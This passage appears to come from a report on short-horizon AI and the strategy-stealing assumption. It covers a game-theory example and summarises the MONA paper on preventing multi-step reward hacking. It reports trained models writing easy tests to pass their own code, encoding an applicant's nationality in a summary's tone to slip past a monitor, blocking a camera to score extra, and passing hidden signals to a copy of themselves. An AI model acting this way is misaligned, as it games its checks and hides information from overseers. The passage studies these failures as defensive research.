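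Wei Dai gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the AI is getting into better positions and still not know how to do the same. The only solution is to hand every decision to another AI that plays to win.

Christiano answered that people's AI would use the same methods as the other AI to find good strategies itself, so it wouldn't have to observe and copy the other AI's moves. He used "short-term preference" broadly enough to include asking the AI to acquire influence that people can use later, while keeping them in control. Wei Dai pointed out that this was much broader than some of Christiano's earlier examples, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug.

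An AI that carries out this broader request would have to plan far ahead, even if people decided what to do with the results. That would make it a planner in this report's sense, so people who had one wouldn't be relying only on short-horizon AIs. Barak and Edelman hope that people can compete without giving any AI such a task.

### A game in which copying fails

Wei Dai later gave an example in which copying doesn't help even though both sides plan equally well. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that only one can win. B cares only about winning, but A would be fairly happy for B to win.

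| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and can press a dangerous button, pass or surrender. A player who presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both players lose. If A passes, player B gets the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passes, B expects 1.8 points from pressing the button and 1.5 from passing, so B will press it. A would then expect only 1.2 points. A could press the button first for 1.8 points, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins without pressing the button because A knows B would press it if A passed.

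A has the same button as B, but it is less useful to A because A has more to lose from a disaster. If B also got 2 points when the other side won, B would expect 2.5 points from passing and would not press the button. A could then pass too, and each would have an even chance of winning.

The result also depends on the chance that pressing the button causes disaster. A surrenders only if that chance is between one third and one half. If it is below one third, A presses the button first. If it is above one half, B won't press it, so A can safely pass.

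The strategy-stealing argument fails here because the game isn't zero-sum and both players can lose. Some defenders of the assumption reply that, once people have reliable AIs, competition for resources in the distant future will be close enough to zero-sum for the argument to work. Wei Dai disagrees, because wars could destroy those resources and a race to claim them could waste them.

People who hold 99% of the resources may not need to copy an AI's strategy. Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a small minority from doing something harmful. This helps only if the majority notices what the AI is doing in time, agrees on a response, and isn't deterred by the AI's threats.

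### Letting people supply the foresight

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to train an AI that follows long plans without learning to look for them itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward, including later rewards. A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

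immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or another system, decides whether to approve an action by predicting how useful it will be later, without waiting to see what happens.

Suppose an agent can take 3 points now or start a plan that earns 10 points later. The agent starts the plan if the overseer expects it to work and gives its first step 8 points of approval, but takes the 3 points if the overseer doesn't understand the plan and gives that step only 2. The approval works like the value of the next position in Bellman's equation, except that it comes from the overseer's judgement.

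Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. They tested MONA in three environments.

| Environment | Intended task | What ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write good tests for a program, then code that passes them | Easy tests, then poor code that passed |
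| Loan applications | Remove the applicant's nationality from a summary, then decide using only the summary | Summaries that secretly signalled the nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes |

The programming environment closely resembles Barak and Edelman's example of an AI that writes its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, which made the second step easier. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned a lower reward during training but wrote better programs. Both models received the same feedback at each step, so the difference came from whether training rewarded the model for setting up its own later reward.

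This supports Barak and Edelman's claim about what happens when developers reward each task separately, although the task tested here had only two steps. The model was also already too good at these problems to improve much, so the researchers had to tell it to behave like a bad programmer. They think this instruction may have affected what it learned.

In the loan environment, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to pass the nationality to itself through the tone of its summary. In one example, a Welsh applicant and an English applicant each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described the finances as healthy for the Welsh applicant, whom the model was supposed to accept, but warned that the English applicant had very little money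 left over.

When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model did much worse, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA model's results didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model that ignored nationality could.

Camera Dropbox allowed longer plans. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step that didn't push one in. The camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an honest agent could score just under 1. An agent that blocked the camera could push in both boxes and earn almost twice as much. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box.

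The researchers then made the overseer's approval less accurate. The agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but that horizon could still be short enough to avoid the hack. So the method could still be useful when the overseer had poor foresight, at least in this simple world.

### What people cannot foresee

If the overseer always knew the true long-term value of an action, a MONA agent would choose as well as a perfect planner. If the overseer instead estimates how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as that expert, because it can pick the best next step in each situation. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results. MONA can therefore produce an agent that outperforms its human overseers, provided they can recognise a good step.

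The MONA paper predicts that a MONA agent will miss good plans that no overseer would approve. Its example is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. An overseer who shared their first impression would have discouraged it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it.

How much people lose by rejecting brilliant but incomprehensible strategies depends on how often those strategies work outside games, which is the same question that divides Barak and Kosoy. If such strategies often work, a rival that uses them could build up a large advantage.

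People could try to make up for an AI's short horizon by consulting better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. But in the loan example, traders in such a market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the hack. The overseer would know the plan's likely reward but not whether the plan was acceptable.

They could also base approval on actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the agent learned to send the copy hidden signals about nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this problem using approval that a model learns, and warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on results, until MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

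MONA also can't stop a hack that takes only one step. In the programming environment, for example, a model could look at the tests and write code that simply returns the expected answers. Developers have to make each step small enough to judge, which gets harder as an AI can do more in a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intend it for much more capable AIs whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. Those AIs are also the most likely to find good plans that people don't understand, so a company using MONA might give up the most just when it needed the protection. A competitor willing to take the risk could train its AI on results and keep any such plans it found.
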